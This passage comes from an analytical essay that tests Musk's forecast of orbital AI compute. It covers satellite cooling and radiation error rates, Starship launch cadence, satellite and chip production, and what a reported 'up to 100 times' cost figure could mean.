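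The hard part is moving heat from the chips to the radiators continuously for years. According to TechSpot, the AI1 would do this with pumped liquid, probably ammonia, which the International Space Station already uses. It would have spare pumping loops and shields against micrometeoroids, because a leak that emptied every loop would disable the whole satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer systems without moving parts for reliability, although these are harder to build for 120 kilowatts than for one kilowatt. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes avoiding much of the plumbing by combining solar cells, chips and radiator in each section of one long panel.

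### Particle radiation

Space is also full of fast protons and heavier nuclei. The atmosphere protects computers on the ground from these particles, but in orbit they gradually build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until, after some years, the chip stops working properly. Engineers measure this effect as the total absorbed dose, in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit or upset a calculation without damaging the chip.

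Satellite builders traditionally use chips designed to resist radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules this out for orbital AI because such chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. The alternative is ordinary data center chips. To test how well they survive radiation, Google's researchers took a standard server with one of the company's Trillium TPUs to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. They aimed a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons at the chip while it ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete AI model at full power.

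They estimated that a chip in Suncatcher's planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. At its strongest, the beam delivered the five-year dose in 45 seconds. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to misbehave at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose they tried, which they gave to a single chip. The accumulated dose therefore seems unlikely to destroy such chips within five years.

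Momentary errors matter more. The team measured the average dose a chip absorbed between errors. Dividing that dose by 150 rads a year gives the expected time between errors in orbit. The table extends this to larger numbers of chips, assuming they are all as sensitive as the Trillium.

| Type of error | Dose per error | One chip | 72 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | About 17 rads | Every 6 weeks | Every 14 hours | Every 6 minutes |
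| Memory error the chip detects but can't correct | About 44 rads | Every 15 weeks | Every 36 hours | Every 15 minutes |
| Crash of the chip's system | About 5,000 rads | Every 33 years | Every 6 months | Every 29 hours |

These rates are tolerable for a satellite that answers users' requests. At one request a second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect about one corrupted answer in three million, and language models already make mistakes far more often than that. Errors are a greater risk in training, because a wrong number can enter the model itself and spread through all the later calculations. If 10,000 chips worked on one job, such an error would occur about ten times an hour. The researchers leave open how much this would harm a training run.

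Operators can do a lot to protect against errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining error-correcting memory with repeating critical calculations, saving the work regularly, and checking whether the output makes sense. Each of these uses some computing power, so chips on a protected satellite do slightly less useful work per watt than the same chips on the ground.

Google's results don't apply directly to the AI1, because Nvidia's chips have a different design. Chips had been growing less sensitive to radiation with each generation, but Google's researchers note that this trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation, so Rubin may be no less sensitive than its predecessors. Shielding also adds weight. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a closed box around a full-size server rack would weigh about 250 kilograms, more than a tenth of the June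 design's implied mass. SpaceX could reduce that weight with a more compact layout, or by placing other equipment where it blocks particles.

### Failed chips stay failed

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, such as cracked solder joints and worn-out power supplies. On the ground, a technician swaps in a new part, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe as simple and cheap. Since nobody can do that in orbit, the simplest solution they suggest is to launch spare chips.

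The number of spare chips a satellite needs depends on their failure rate in orbit, which nobody has yet measured. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, 77 percent would still work after five years (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so an operator who wanted full capacity at the end would have to launch about 30 percent more chips than the satellite can power at once. Letting capacity decline might make more sense, since five-year-old chips are nearly obsolete and capacity would still average close to 90 percent over the five years. Losses on this scale would make orbital compute more expensive but not unviable.

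Failures in shared equipment are worse. A data center can fix a failed pump the same day, with only a few racks out of service, but if an AI1 loses its cooling, its main power converter or its laser terminals, all 72 chips become useless. The satellite's useful life may therefore depend more on pumps, hinges and electronics than on AI chips. SpaceX has an advantage here because it has built and operated thousands of Starlink satellites, and TechSpot reports that the AI1 borrows heavily from the Starlink V3. However, that technology has not yet been used for a pumped cooling system serving a full rack of AI chips.

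### Why answering is easier than training

Chips working on the same problem must exchange data, and the amount depends heavily on the kind of work. To train a large model, thousands of chips typically each process a different batch of examples, then pool their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it would take 16 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, which is about the best that commercial laser links between satellites offer. Because the exchange happens at every step of training, the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

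Answering a request puts almost no load on the link. A thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes, which the link could send in half a microsecond. Uploading a new model is also quick, since a terabyte takes 80 seconds at full speed. The heavy traffic is between the rack's 72 chips, which are joined by short cables inside the satellite.

Google wants its satellites to do both kinds of work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link between satellites would have to carry about 10 terabits a second, a hundred times more than the best links carry today. Data centers on the ground already have equipment that can do this, but it needs hundreds of microwatts of incoming light. Over 5,000 kilometers, a laser beam spreads into a spot at least 95 meters in radius, and the receiver collects less than two microwatts. At long range, the light received falls with the square of the distance,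 so Google would fly the satellites very close together. In its example, 81 of them stay within a kilometer of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, the team reached 0.8 terabits a second in each direction, well short of the target but far more than commercial satellite links carry.

The AI1 could hardly fly in such a formation, because its wingspan is more than half the smallest gap between neighbors. Suncatcher is largely alone among orbital data center projects in planning fast links so that satellites can share one job, according to *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026). The integrated-panel design instead keeps its chips on one structure and joins modules half a meter apart with copper cables at 800 gigabits a second.

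On the worldwide reading of Musk's forecast, more than half of the world's new compute would go into orbit. If satellites like the AI1 can't train large models together, that would make sense only if more than half of new compute were for jobs that fit on a single rack. This is plausible, because billions of separate requests can run on separate racks, and some stages of training, such as generating practice answers for a model to learn from, also need little communication. But the restriction still leaves the largest training runs on Earth and narrows the market for orbital compute.

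### What has run in orbit so far

Starcloud, which Nvidia backs, launched an H100 chip on its Starcloud-1 satellite in November 2025. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), the satellite was running Google's Gemma model in December, and that month it also trained nanoGPT, a very small language model, on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that a powerful data center chip could survive a launch and do useful work in orbit, including a little training. However, a single H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so the experiment did not test cooling for a whole rack. It also did not test data exchange between satellites.

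Google had planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). It launched one on 1 October 2026 and now plans to launch a linked pair in 2027. Before the launch, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes to simulate the rocket's vibration. After the launch, they spent about three weeks checking its systems. In the last week of October, the satellite sent down a haiku by the AI model Gemma 4 as it passed over Svalbard. Beals (2026) called this the first AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit, in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*.

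The satellite's TPUs can run only in short bursts, but reports disagree about how long and why. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) gives a limit of 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on TechCrunch, gives 20 minutes and attributes it to the one-kilowatt power supply. Both explanations may be right, since a small satellite can store only limited amounts of electricity and heat. We can't infer much about larger designs from either limit, because by the calculation above, a kilowatt needs less than one square meter of radiator at 60 degrees. Beals called the flight "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space.

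The haiku showed that the chip, the software and the radio link had survived the launch. Google still had to test how the TPUs cope with heat and radiation, and one small satellite can measure error rates only roughly. If it ran one TPU for 20 minutes per orbit, a chip would be on for about a fifth of the time. At the rate measured in the cyclotron, Google should then expect about two silent errors in the whole planned year. Ten errors would be a clear sign that the laboratory figures were too low, but engineers could learn little from one or three. No one will have run a full rack continuously in orbit, with a pumped cooling system, until SpaceX flies the AI1. Notebookcheck reports that the first prototypes should go up in early 2027. Even if they do, SpaceX will have less than two years of experience with them by late 2028. Google's researchers expect such satellites to last five years,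 so SpaceX will have to build most of the fleet before it knows how the first ones age.

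## How many satellites, launches and chips the forecast needs each month

Two formulas convert a target for new orbital compute into a number of rocket flights:

*satellites per month = target power ÷ power per satellite*

*flights per month = satellites per month × mass per satellite ÷ payload per flight*

Suppose the target is one gigawatt a month. SpaceX lists the AI1 satellite's average computing power as 120 kilowatts, so the target requires 1,000,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 8,300 satellites. If each weighs two metric tons, the total is about 16,700 tons. Launching that would take 167 Starship flights a month at 100 tons per flight, or five to six a day. Google's engineers similarly estimate that about 10,000 satellites would match a one-gigawatt data center on the ground, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再抛狂言：AI算力将100%搬上太空* (2026).

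### Weight and payload

The two-ton weight and the 100-ton payload are both open to question. The weight is an estimate based on SpaceX's ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, which could refer to peak or average power. The payload is the figure for low Earth orbit that Brett Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, gave in the interview 张 reports.

Combining the two formulas shows what matters:

*flights per month = target power ÷ (kilowatts per ton × tons per flight)*

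When Musk enlarged the AI1 from 150 to 250 kilowatts of peak power, he reduced the number of satellites SpaceX has to build, but the number of flights stays the same unless the larger satellite also provides more computing per ton.

| Assumption | Average kW per ton | Tons per flight | Flights per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, as above | 60 | 100 | 167 |
| AI1, if 70 kW per ton means peak power | 56 | 100 | 179 |
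| AI1, if it means average power | 70 | 100 | 143 |
| Enlarged AI1, low end of its average power | 45 | 100 | 223 |
| SpaceX's long-term target | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI1 at 56 kW per ton, reduced payload to its real orbit | 56 | 63 | 283 |
| AI1, carried 26 at a time | 56 | 56 | 321 |

The long-term target comes from the S-1, the filing for SpaceX's stock market listing. *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (Eka, 2026) reports that SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of compute a year by the late 2020s, and that this means putting about a million tons into orbit annually. That is 100 kilowatts per ton, and the AI1 falls well short of it on either reading of its ratio.

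The reduced payload is an estimate. A rocket that flies east gets a push from the Earth's rotation, but the AI1's sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles, so most of that push is lost. That loss and the orbit's fairly high altitude of 600 kilometers together require roughly 0.6 kilometers per second of extra speed. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 kilometers per second, the mass reaching orbit falls by 15 percent, by the rocket equation (1 − e^(−0.6/3.7) ≈ 0.15). That mass includes the upper stage. If the stage weighs 150 tons with its landing fuel and the cargo weighs 100 tons, the loss is 15 percent of 250 tons, or about 37 tons, and all of it comes out of the cargo. SpaceX could recover a little by releasing the satellites low and letting them climb with their own thrusters.

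The last row covers the case in which Starship can fit no more AI1s per launch than it has so far carried Starlink V3s, SpaceX's newest internet satellites. A folded AI1 includes a large solar array and large radiators, so volume rather than weight may limit how many fit.

The calculations below use 179 flights per gigawatt, which is neither the lowest nor the highest estimate. The next table applies this figure to the number of gigawatts that monthly additions in orbit would have to exceed under different readings of Musk's forecast.

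| Reading of the forecast | GW per month | Satellites per month | Flights per month | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX alone, if its ground plans fail | 0.2 | 1,700 | 36 | 1.2 |
| SpaceX alone, at its planned pace | 0.83 | 6,900 | 148 | 5 |
| World, one chip supply, low case | 2.5 | 20,800 | 446 | 15 |
| World, one chip supply, high case | 8.5 | 70,800 | 1,518 | 50 |
| World, extra chips for orbit, high case | 17 | 141,700 | 3,036 | 100 |

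The choice of how to interpret the forecast changes the number of flights 85-fold, while the assumptions about satellite weight and rocket payload change it about threefold. Halving the satellite's weight saves as many flights as doubling the rocket's payload.

SpaceX's long-term plans fit the high case for the world quite well, but their date is later. The planned 100 gigawatts a year is 8.3 a month, and launching the planned million tons a year at 100 tons a flight would take 10,000 flights. Musk has set that flight rate as a target for 2030, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* So if AI additions on the ground keep growing at their recent pace, matching them in orbit at the end of 2028 would take a launch rate that SpaceX does not expect until a year or more later.

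### Starship's record in 2026

Starship has two parts, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage that SpaceX calls the ship. The current version first flew on 22 May 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). It has flown three more times since.

| Flight | Date in 2026 | Days since the last flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | | First flight of the current version |
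| 13 | Planned for 16 July | About 55 | First test of Starlink V3 satellites in space; ship came down in the ocean |
| 14 | 28 September | About 74 | First to reach orbit; released 26 Starlink V3 satellites |
| 15 | 13 November | 46 | Released 26 more; launch tower caught the ship |
| 16 | 16 December at the earliest | 33 | Due to carry another 26 |

Flight 15 was the most important for orbital compute. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), the ship flew for about 22.5 hours and relit an engine to leave orbit, and then the mechanical arms of the tower it had left the day before caught it. SpaceX had never tried to catch a ship before. The booster was supposed to return as well, but it diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm.

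The gaps between Starship flights are getting shorter. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that the next mission will come 33 days after the last, the shortest interval yet, if SpaceX keeps to the date. 林 (2026) reports in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* that SpaceX fired the engines of the next booster and ship on the ground on 5 December. So Starship now flies about once a month, and it has not yet demonstrated a payload of 100 tons. If a Starlink V3 satellite weighs about two tons, 26 of them weigh a little over 50 tons.

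Reuse is further behind than the catch in November might suggest. SpaceX has caught a booster three times, all in 2024 and 2025 with an older version of the rocket. It has flown two of those boosters again, each more than four months after its previous launch. No ship has flown twice. At 148 flights a month, SpaceX would need 148 ships if each took a month to prepare for its next flight, and about 35 if each took a week. If it could not reuse ships, it would have to build five a day.

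The launch sites are also a limit. Johnsen said in June that SpaceX was building two towers in Texas, that one at Cape Canaveral in Florida was nearly finished, and that work on a second there would begin within a year. With four towers, each would have to launch more than once a day to reach 148 flights a month. The low case for the world needs almost four launches a day from each tower, and the high case needs more than twelve, or one every two hours. At the start of 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Air Force had together cleared up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. Regulators can raise those limits, but 145 launches a year would put up only about 0.07 gigawatts a month, even if every one carried AI satellites.

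Falcon, the rocket SpaceX relies on now, can't fill the gap. SpaceX (2026) reports in its August earnings call 78 launches carrying 1,041 tons in the first half of the year, or 13 tons a launch. PitchBook (2026) counts 165 Falcon 9 missions in 2025, when SpaceX accounted for about half the world's orbital launches. If every Falcon launch carried only AI1s, the fleet would add about ten megawatts a month.

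### Two years of growth

Flights would have to grow by about 23 percent a month to go from one in December 2026 to 148 in December 2028. The low case for the world requires growth of 29 percent a month, and the high case 36 percent. The table shows how much the results depend on the growth rate, assuming that every flight carries 100 tons of AI1s.

| Starship flights double every | Flights in December 2028 | Compute launched that month |
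|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 0.02 GW |
| 6 months | 16 | 0.09 GW |
| 4 months | 64 | 0.36 GW |
| 3 months | 256 | 1.4 GW |
| 2 months | 4,096 | 23 GW |

Falcon 9 launches never grew nearly this fast. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in 2017, when it launched 18 times, and took eight years to reach 165 launches a year. Its best years after that were 2020 and 2022, when launches roughly doubled. Starship might do better, because SpaceX has learned a great deal from Falcon and because Starship will have as many Starlink and AI satellites to launch as SpaceX can build, whereas Falcon had to wait for customers with something to launch. But even if Starship launches doubled every six months, which would be remarkable for a rocket this large, SpaceX would reach less than half of the lowest figure, 0.2 gigawatts a month.

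Musk expects much faster growth. On the August call he said that "probably a year from now" Starship would be making at least one flight a day. To get there from one flight a month in December, the flight rate would have to grow by more than 50 percent a month until August 2027. Even then, daily flights would launch only 0.17 gigawatts of AI1s a month. But after that, growth of about 10 percent a month would be enough to reach 0.83 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which seems quite possible for a company that had already grown so fast. Most of the forecast's launch risk therefore falls in the next nine months or so, and outsiders will be able to see fairly soon whether flights are increasing fast enough.

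An even earlier test is Musk's prediction, on the same call, that SpaceX would have about 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit in roughly the second quarter of 2027. He said Starlink needs that many before they noticeably improve the service. Flights 14 to 16 will have delivered 78 if the December launch succeeds. Delivering the other 922 at 26 per flight would take 36 more flights, so Starship would have to average six a month in the first half of 2027. Musk also tentatively scheduled Flight 14 for the end of August, and it flew four weeks later. That is a modest delay for a new rocket, but it would matter if it recurred at every step.

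These satellites also compete with the AI1 for room on flights. SpaceX eventually wants 100,000 Starlink V3s, as well as a new generation of satellites for mobile phones, and it has promised NASA a Moon lander that must refuel in orbit. Flights used for these purposes add no computing power in orbit.

### Building the satellites

SpaceX argues that it has already done most of the work on the AI satellites. Its STARMIND page describes them as "more streamlined" than the Starlink satellites the company already makes in quantity, and SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) lists "scaled satellite manufacturing" among the strengths that will let it deploy the AI satellites rapidly. Johnsen described the AI1 as an enlarged Starlink V3 with bigger solar panels, a large metal radiator, and a rack of Nvidia chips in place of the communications equipment. It keeps the V3's laser links and propulsion system.

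Johnsen's account shows that SpaceX is building on earlier work, and few other companies have run thousands of satellites. But the STARMIND page also says that the AI satellites use "proven technology", while The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes the company's filing as referring to "unproven technologies". "Proven" fits the parts the AI1 inherits from Starlink, but "unproven" fits the pumped cooling and rack of chips that make it an AI satellite.

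Making enough satellites is the greater difficulty. SpaceX launched 1,041 tons in the first half of 2026. If all of that had been V2 Minis, the current Starlink model, at 575 kilograms each, it would suggest that SpaceX makes about 300 satellites a month, or 1,800 in six months. The true figure is a little lower, since some launches carried customers' payloads. To add 0.83 gigawatts a month, SpaceX would need 6,900 AI1s a month, 23 times as many, each weighing nearly four times as much as a V2 Mini. It would have to launch 10,000 AI1s about every six weeks. Johnsen said in June that SpaceX had launched more than 10,000 satellites in the six years since it began producing them in volume.

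A count of satellites understates the increase in production, because each AI1 needs about 600 square meters of solar panel, against 105 for a V2 Mini. SpaceX therefore now makes at most about 0.03 square kilometers of panel a month for Starlink, and 6,900 AI1s would need more than four square kilometers, well over a hundred times as much. Factories on Earth already produce solar cells on a far larger scale than this, but SpaceX would still have to turn them into light, folding arrays that survive a launch, at a rate nobody has attempted.

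SpaceX is building a plant to make the satellites, the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas. The STARMIND page says this will allow the production of "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027". If the factory made 5,000 a year, that would be about 420 satellites, or 0.05 gigawatts, a month. This is far short of the 83,000 a year needed to match the company's planned pace on the ground, and SpaceX would have about twelve months after opening the factory to reach that rate.

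Musk told investors in August that SpaceX had redesigned Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Rubin chips for the satellite, and that the new version was so much simpler and cheaper that the company would also use it on the ground. A single production line could then supply both, which could help considerably because SpaceX would learn to build the most expensive part of the satellite in volume before it had many rockets to carry it.

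Johnsen is more cautious about scale than Musk. He told his interviewer that whenever he calls orbital compute a natural next step, his engineers insist that he also say how much work remains. He called launching gigawatts of compute a year a very big challenge. One gigawatt a year would need about 700 satellites and 15 Starship flights a month, which is demanding but imaginable for late 2028. If Musk's forecast is read as covering only SpaceX, it needs about ten times that.

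### Chips

An enlarged AI1 holds 72 chips and uses an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts for computing, or about 2.6 kilowatts per chip at the middle of that range. A gigawatt therefore takes about 390,000 chips. Musk expects Nvidia to deliver about 200,000 a month to SpaceX in 2027. If the company launched them all, leaving none for its data centers, it would add about half a gigawatt a month in orbit.

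This makes the forecast easier to meet for SpaceX alone, because each chip sent to orbit is one fewer on the ground. If SpaceX had enough chips for 0.83 gigawatts a month in total, orbit would lead once it received more than half, or a little over 0.4 gigawatts. That would require about 3,500 satellites and 75 flights a month, which Starship could barely reach if it doubled its flights every four months. This is the most favorable version of the forecast that still assumes SpaceX carries out its plans.

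It is less clear why SpaceX would divide its chips this way. The company plans more power and cooling on the ground than its chips can use, because chips cost much more than the equipment around them. If it has 15 gigawatts of power and about ten of compute at the end of 2027, as Musk expected in August, nearly five gigawatts will be idle, enough to run almost two million more chips. SpaceX can start earning money from a chip as soon as it is installed on the ground, while a chip for a satellite has to wait for a rocket, and nobody can repair it after launch. SpaceX might launch chips anyway to gain experience, or because it expected to run out of sites later. But as long as it has empty data halls with power, it has little reason to send most of its chips into space.

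The world reading is much harder to meet because more than half of all new AI compute would have to be launched into orbit. That is about 1 million Rubin-class chips a month in the low case and 3.3 million in the high case, or five to seventeen times SpaceX's expected deliveries in 2027. Some of the world's chips are also unavailable to SpaceX. Google makes its TPUs largely for its own use, and Chinese makers mainly supply Chinese buyers. If a quarter of the world's new compute were unavailable, SpaceX and any other satellite operators would need two-thirds of the rest.

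Other companies can also launch chips, and their satellites would count if the forecast is read as covering the whole world. 凤凰网 reports that the startup Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 satellites and raised $250 million in August. If each satellite had the AI1's computing power, 88,000 would total about ten gigawatts, but $250 million would pay for very little of that. Starcloud would also need a cheap heavy rocket, which for now probably means waiting for Starship.

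SpaceX warned in its S-1 that it could not currently secure all the chips it needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. Musk sounded more confident in August, when he said that Nvidia would send SpaceX a very significant share of its 2027 output. He also told investors that memory was now the limiting factor for the whole industry, with output growing about 20 percent a year while demand grew 200 percent. If he is right, the world will add less compute in 2028 than recent trends suggest, and fewer chips would have to go to orbit to exceed what is added on Earth. But orbit would still need more than half of the industry's output, while other data center owners bid for the same chips.

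### Terafab

To address the shortage, SpaceX plans to build a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla and Intel. Johnsen said in June that launching 100 gigawatts of compute a year would require a steady supply of chips, protected from tariffs. New chip factories often fail because they lack customers. SpaceX and Tesla would promise to buy everything Terafab made, which he thinks removes that danger and leaves only the risk of losing the money invested. He also hopes that people from outside the industry will question manufacturing steps that chipmakers take for granted.

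At full size, Terafab would make 100 gigawatts of AI hardware a year. The world was adding two to four gigawatts a month in mid-2026, or 24 to 48 a year, so Terafab would make two to four times as much as all of today's chipmakers together. Nobody has built chip capacity on that scale, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a factory for advanced chips. Intel's participation is important because it has run such factories.

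Terafab will come too late for this forecast in any case. Heffernan, relying on Tom's Hardware, describes two plants. A research factory is due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, in mid-2027. The large plant in Grimes County, Texas, is due to begin volume production in mid-2030, eighteen months after Musk's forecast date. Advanced chips then take several months to make and package, so the first large batches of satellites with Terafab chips would probably fly around the end of 2030. The research factory might produce some chips earlier, but its purpose is to develop a manufacturing process, and such plants make few chips for sale.

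Until then, any chips SpaceX launches will have to come from the same manufacturers that supply data centers on the ground, so the lower range of 2.5 to 8.5 gigawatts a month applies to 2028.

### Was Starship the hard part?

Shaun Maguire, the Sequoia partner whose revenue model prompted Musk's post, has argued that Starship was 99 percent of the difficulty. On this view, the rest is the kind of engineering SpaceX does routinely, and orbital compute should follow quickly now that Starship reaches orbit and returns. SpaceX's S-1 supports part of this argument, since it says the company's growth strategy depends on developing Starship "at scale".

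The problem with Maguire's argument is the phrase "at scale". SpaceX has shown that a Starship can reach orbit, release satellites and return to its tower, but not that the same ship can fly again, let alone within a week. The forecast depends far more on that kind of reuse than on another successful test. The table compares what SpaceX does now with what it would have to do each month.

| Each month | Now | For 0.83 GW | For 2.5 GW |
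|---|---|---|---|
| Starship flights | About 1 | 148 | 446 |
| Satellites built | At most 300 Starlinks | 6,900 AI1s | 20,800 AI1s |
| Solar panel for satellites | At most 0.03 km² | 4.2 km² | 12.5 km² |
| AI chips | 200,000 expected in 2027, for all uses | 320,000 | 970,000 |

Launch is one of the largest gaps, so Maguire is right to put Starship at the center. But SpaceX would also have to expand its solar panel output by a similar factor. And even if Starship could fly as often as SpaceX liked from tomorrow, the Gigasat Factory would still open in late 2027 at the earliest, and in its first year or so it would have to make more satellites than SpaceX has ever built. In that case, the version of the forecast that covers only SpaceX would be difficult but possible, particularly if the company fell behind in adding computing on the ground.

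An unlimited supply of rockets would be much less decisive for the world as a whole. The chips would still go to the highest bidders, and more than half would have to go to buyers who preferred satellites to data centers on the ground. Maguire's 99 percent figure omits this condition. Cheap, frequent launches would make it possible to send most of the world's new AI chips into orbit, but their owners would do so only if a chip earned more there than on the ground.

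## What "up to 100 times" the cost could mean

If installing a chip in orbit costs 100 times as much as installing it on the ground, hardly anyone will do it, and Musk's forecast fails on cost alone. But press accounts of Corio's remark differ on what she was comparing. A factor of 100 could be about right for the energy supply alone or for one small test satellite, but it is far too high for a whole data center of the kind SpaceX plans.

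### The reported remark

The Information, which hosted the summit, reported that a whole data center in space could cost up to 100 times as much as one on Earth. 星島日報's *太空數據中心成本 「最高可達地面100倍」* (2026), the fullest account in Chinese, opens with the same comparison. Further down, it attributes a different one to Corio, that launching computing hardware into orbit is extremely expensive and can cost up to 100 times as much as building on the ground. 财联社 carried only this second version. Both Chinese reports are translations, and a translator may have combined separate remarks about launch prices and total cost. Her original English sentence would show which comparison she made.

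Besides cost, Corio mentioned that operators still have to find a way to make repairs and upgrades in orbit. 界面's *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026) likewise lists maintenance and upgrades as difficulties separate from cost. According to 星島日報, Corio found orbital computing very interesting but thought it was by no means close.

These accounts give no calculation behind the figure, and no launch price, date or size of data center. The words "up to" make the figure even harder to test, because a study that found an orbital data center cost three times as much as one on Earth wouldn't strictly prove Corio wrong.

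Corio may have been using a rule of thumb, which would explain why the figure came without a method. People who work on spacecraft use round factors like hers. Free Press Journal cites an expert in NPR's coverage of the Suncatcher launch, who said that the cost and complexity of tasks such as servicing hardware grow by a factor of 10, maybe 100, in orbit. There is no evidence that Corio took her number from that expert.

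### Testing four meanings

The tests below use one cost for a gigawatt on the ground and another for a gigawatt in orbit. For the ground, $50 billion is a fair round figure. An estimate by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, reported by Webull, implies about $57 billion. The tests assume that chips and servers cost $35 billion of the $50 billion, and that the building, power equipment and cooling cost the other $15 billion.

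The chips cost the same $35 billion in orbit. A gigawatt of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would weigh about 17,900 tons, based on the middle estimate used earlier for launches. Freetrade's *Star child* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $4,000 per kilogram. Building the satellites might cost $1,000 per kilogram for a design that SpaceX makes by the thousand and $10,000 for a new one in its first years, though both figures are guesses. Building and launching would then cost $2,500 to $14,000 per kilogram, or $45 billion to $250 billion per gigawatt.

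| What Corio may have compared | Cost on the ground | Cost in orbit at 100 times | Estimated cost in orbit at today's launch prices | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total construction, per gigawatt | $50 billion | $5 trillion | $80 billion to $285 billion | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Everything except the chips, per gigawatt | $15 billion | $1.5 trillion | $45 billion to $250 billion | 3 to 17 |
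| Energy supply for five years, per gigawatt | $3.1 billion | $310 billion | $45 billion to $250 billion | 15 to 81 |
| A one-kilowatt prototype | $50,000 | $5 million | Probably millions of dollars | Around 100 or more |

**Total construction.** Because the chips cost the same in both places, all of the extra cost has to come from everything else. If chips make up a share *c* of the ground cost, and the total in orbit is *R* times as high, then the rest must cost *m* times as much in orbit as on the ground:

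*m = (R − c) ÷ (1 − c)*

With *c* at 0.7 and *R* at 100, *m* is 331. Each of the roughly 8,300 AI1s in a gigawatt would have to cost about $600 million, including about $4 million for chips. That is roughly $280,000 per kilogram built and launched. Freetrade puts NASA's Space Shuttle launches at $54,500 per kilogram, so even at Shuttle prices, a gigawatt of AI1s would cost only a little over 20 times as much as a gigawatt on the ground.

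The version in 财联社, which concerns launch costs alone, is less plausible if it compares them with the full cost of building a data center on the ground. At today's prices, launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would cost $27 billion to $72 billion, or between half and one and a half times the cost of building the ground data center. For launch alone to reach $5 trillion, 100 times the ground cost, at $4,000 per kilogram, a satellite would have to weigh 1,250 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, whereas the AI1 weighs about 18 kilograms per kilowatt.

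**Everything except the chips.** On this comparison, satellites would cost 3 to 17 times as much as data centers on Earth, but the ratio depends heavily on which data centers are used. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the filing put the cost of SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, since one rack of Nvidia's GB300s draws less than a fifth of a megawatt and costs several million dollars. Compared with those clusters, the same satellites would cost 17 to 93 times as much. A factor near 100 is therefore possible, but only if expensive satellites are compared with the cheapest buildings in the industry.

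**Energy supply.** A gigawatt running for five years, the expected life of a satellite, uses 43.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $3.1 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A satellite has no separate electricity bill, and nearly everything on it apart from the chips is there to power, cool or support them, so the table compares the whole non-chip cost with the electricity bill on the ground. The non-chip cost is 15 to 81 times that bill, and the upper end rises to 114 times if a large buyer pays only 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This comparison understates the cost on the ground because it omits the substations, backup generators and chillers that a data center also needs, but an executive who buys power might well compare costs this way.

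**A small prototype.** At $50 billion per gigawatt, computing on the ground costs $50,000 per kilowatt. Google's test satellite generates about one kilowatt, so it would reach 100 times the ground cost at $5 million. A one-off spacecraft could easily cost more than that, including design, testing and launch. The multiple should fall as satellites grow, because a larger one doesn't need proportionally more radios, control computers or engineers. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that the startup Starcloud's next satellite would generate about 8 kilowatts. At 100 times the ground cost, it would cost $40 million, and a frugal startup might well spend less.

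Repairs and upgrades would add to all these figures, though not enough to bring the total near 100 times the cost on Earth. Repair costs are limited because an operator can abandon a broken satellite and launch another. Upgrades matter more because a building on the ground can house several generations of chips, while a satellite keeps its first set until it burns up in the atmosphere. If an operator replaced its chips every five years for 20 years, on the ground it would pay for one building and four sets of chips, or $155 billion per gigawatt before electricity. In orbit it would pay for four complete fleets, or $320 billion to $1,140 billion, two to seven times as much.

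Corio's figure is therefore believable for small satellites at today's prices, and perhaps for the energy supply. But it is at least ten times too high for the total cost of a large fleet of AI1s, unless the satellites turn out to be far heavier or far more expensive to build than SpaceX's published figures suggest.

### Chanos's $5 trillion

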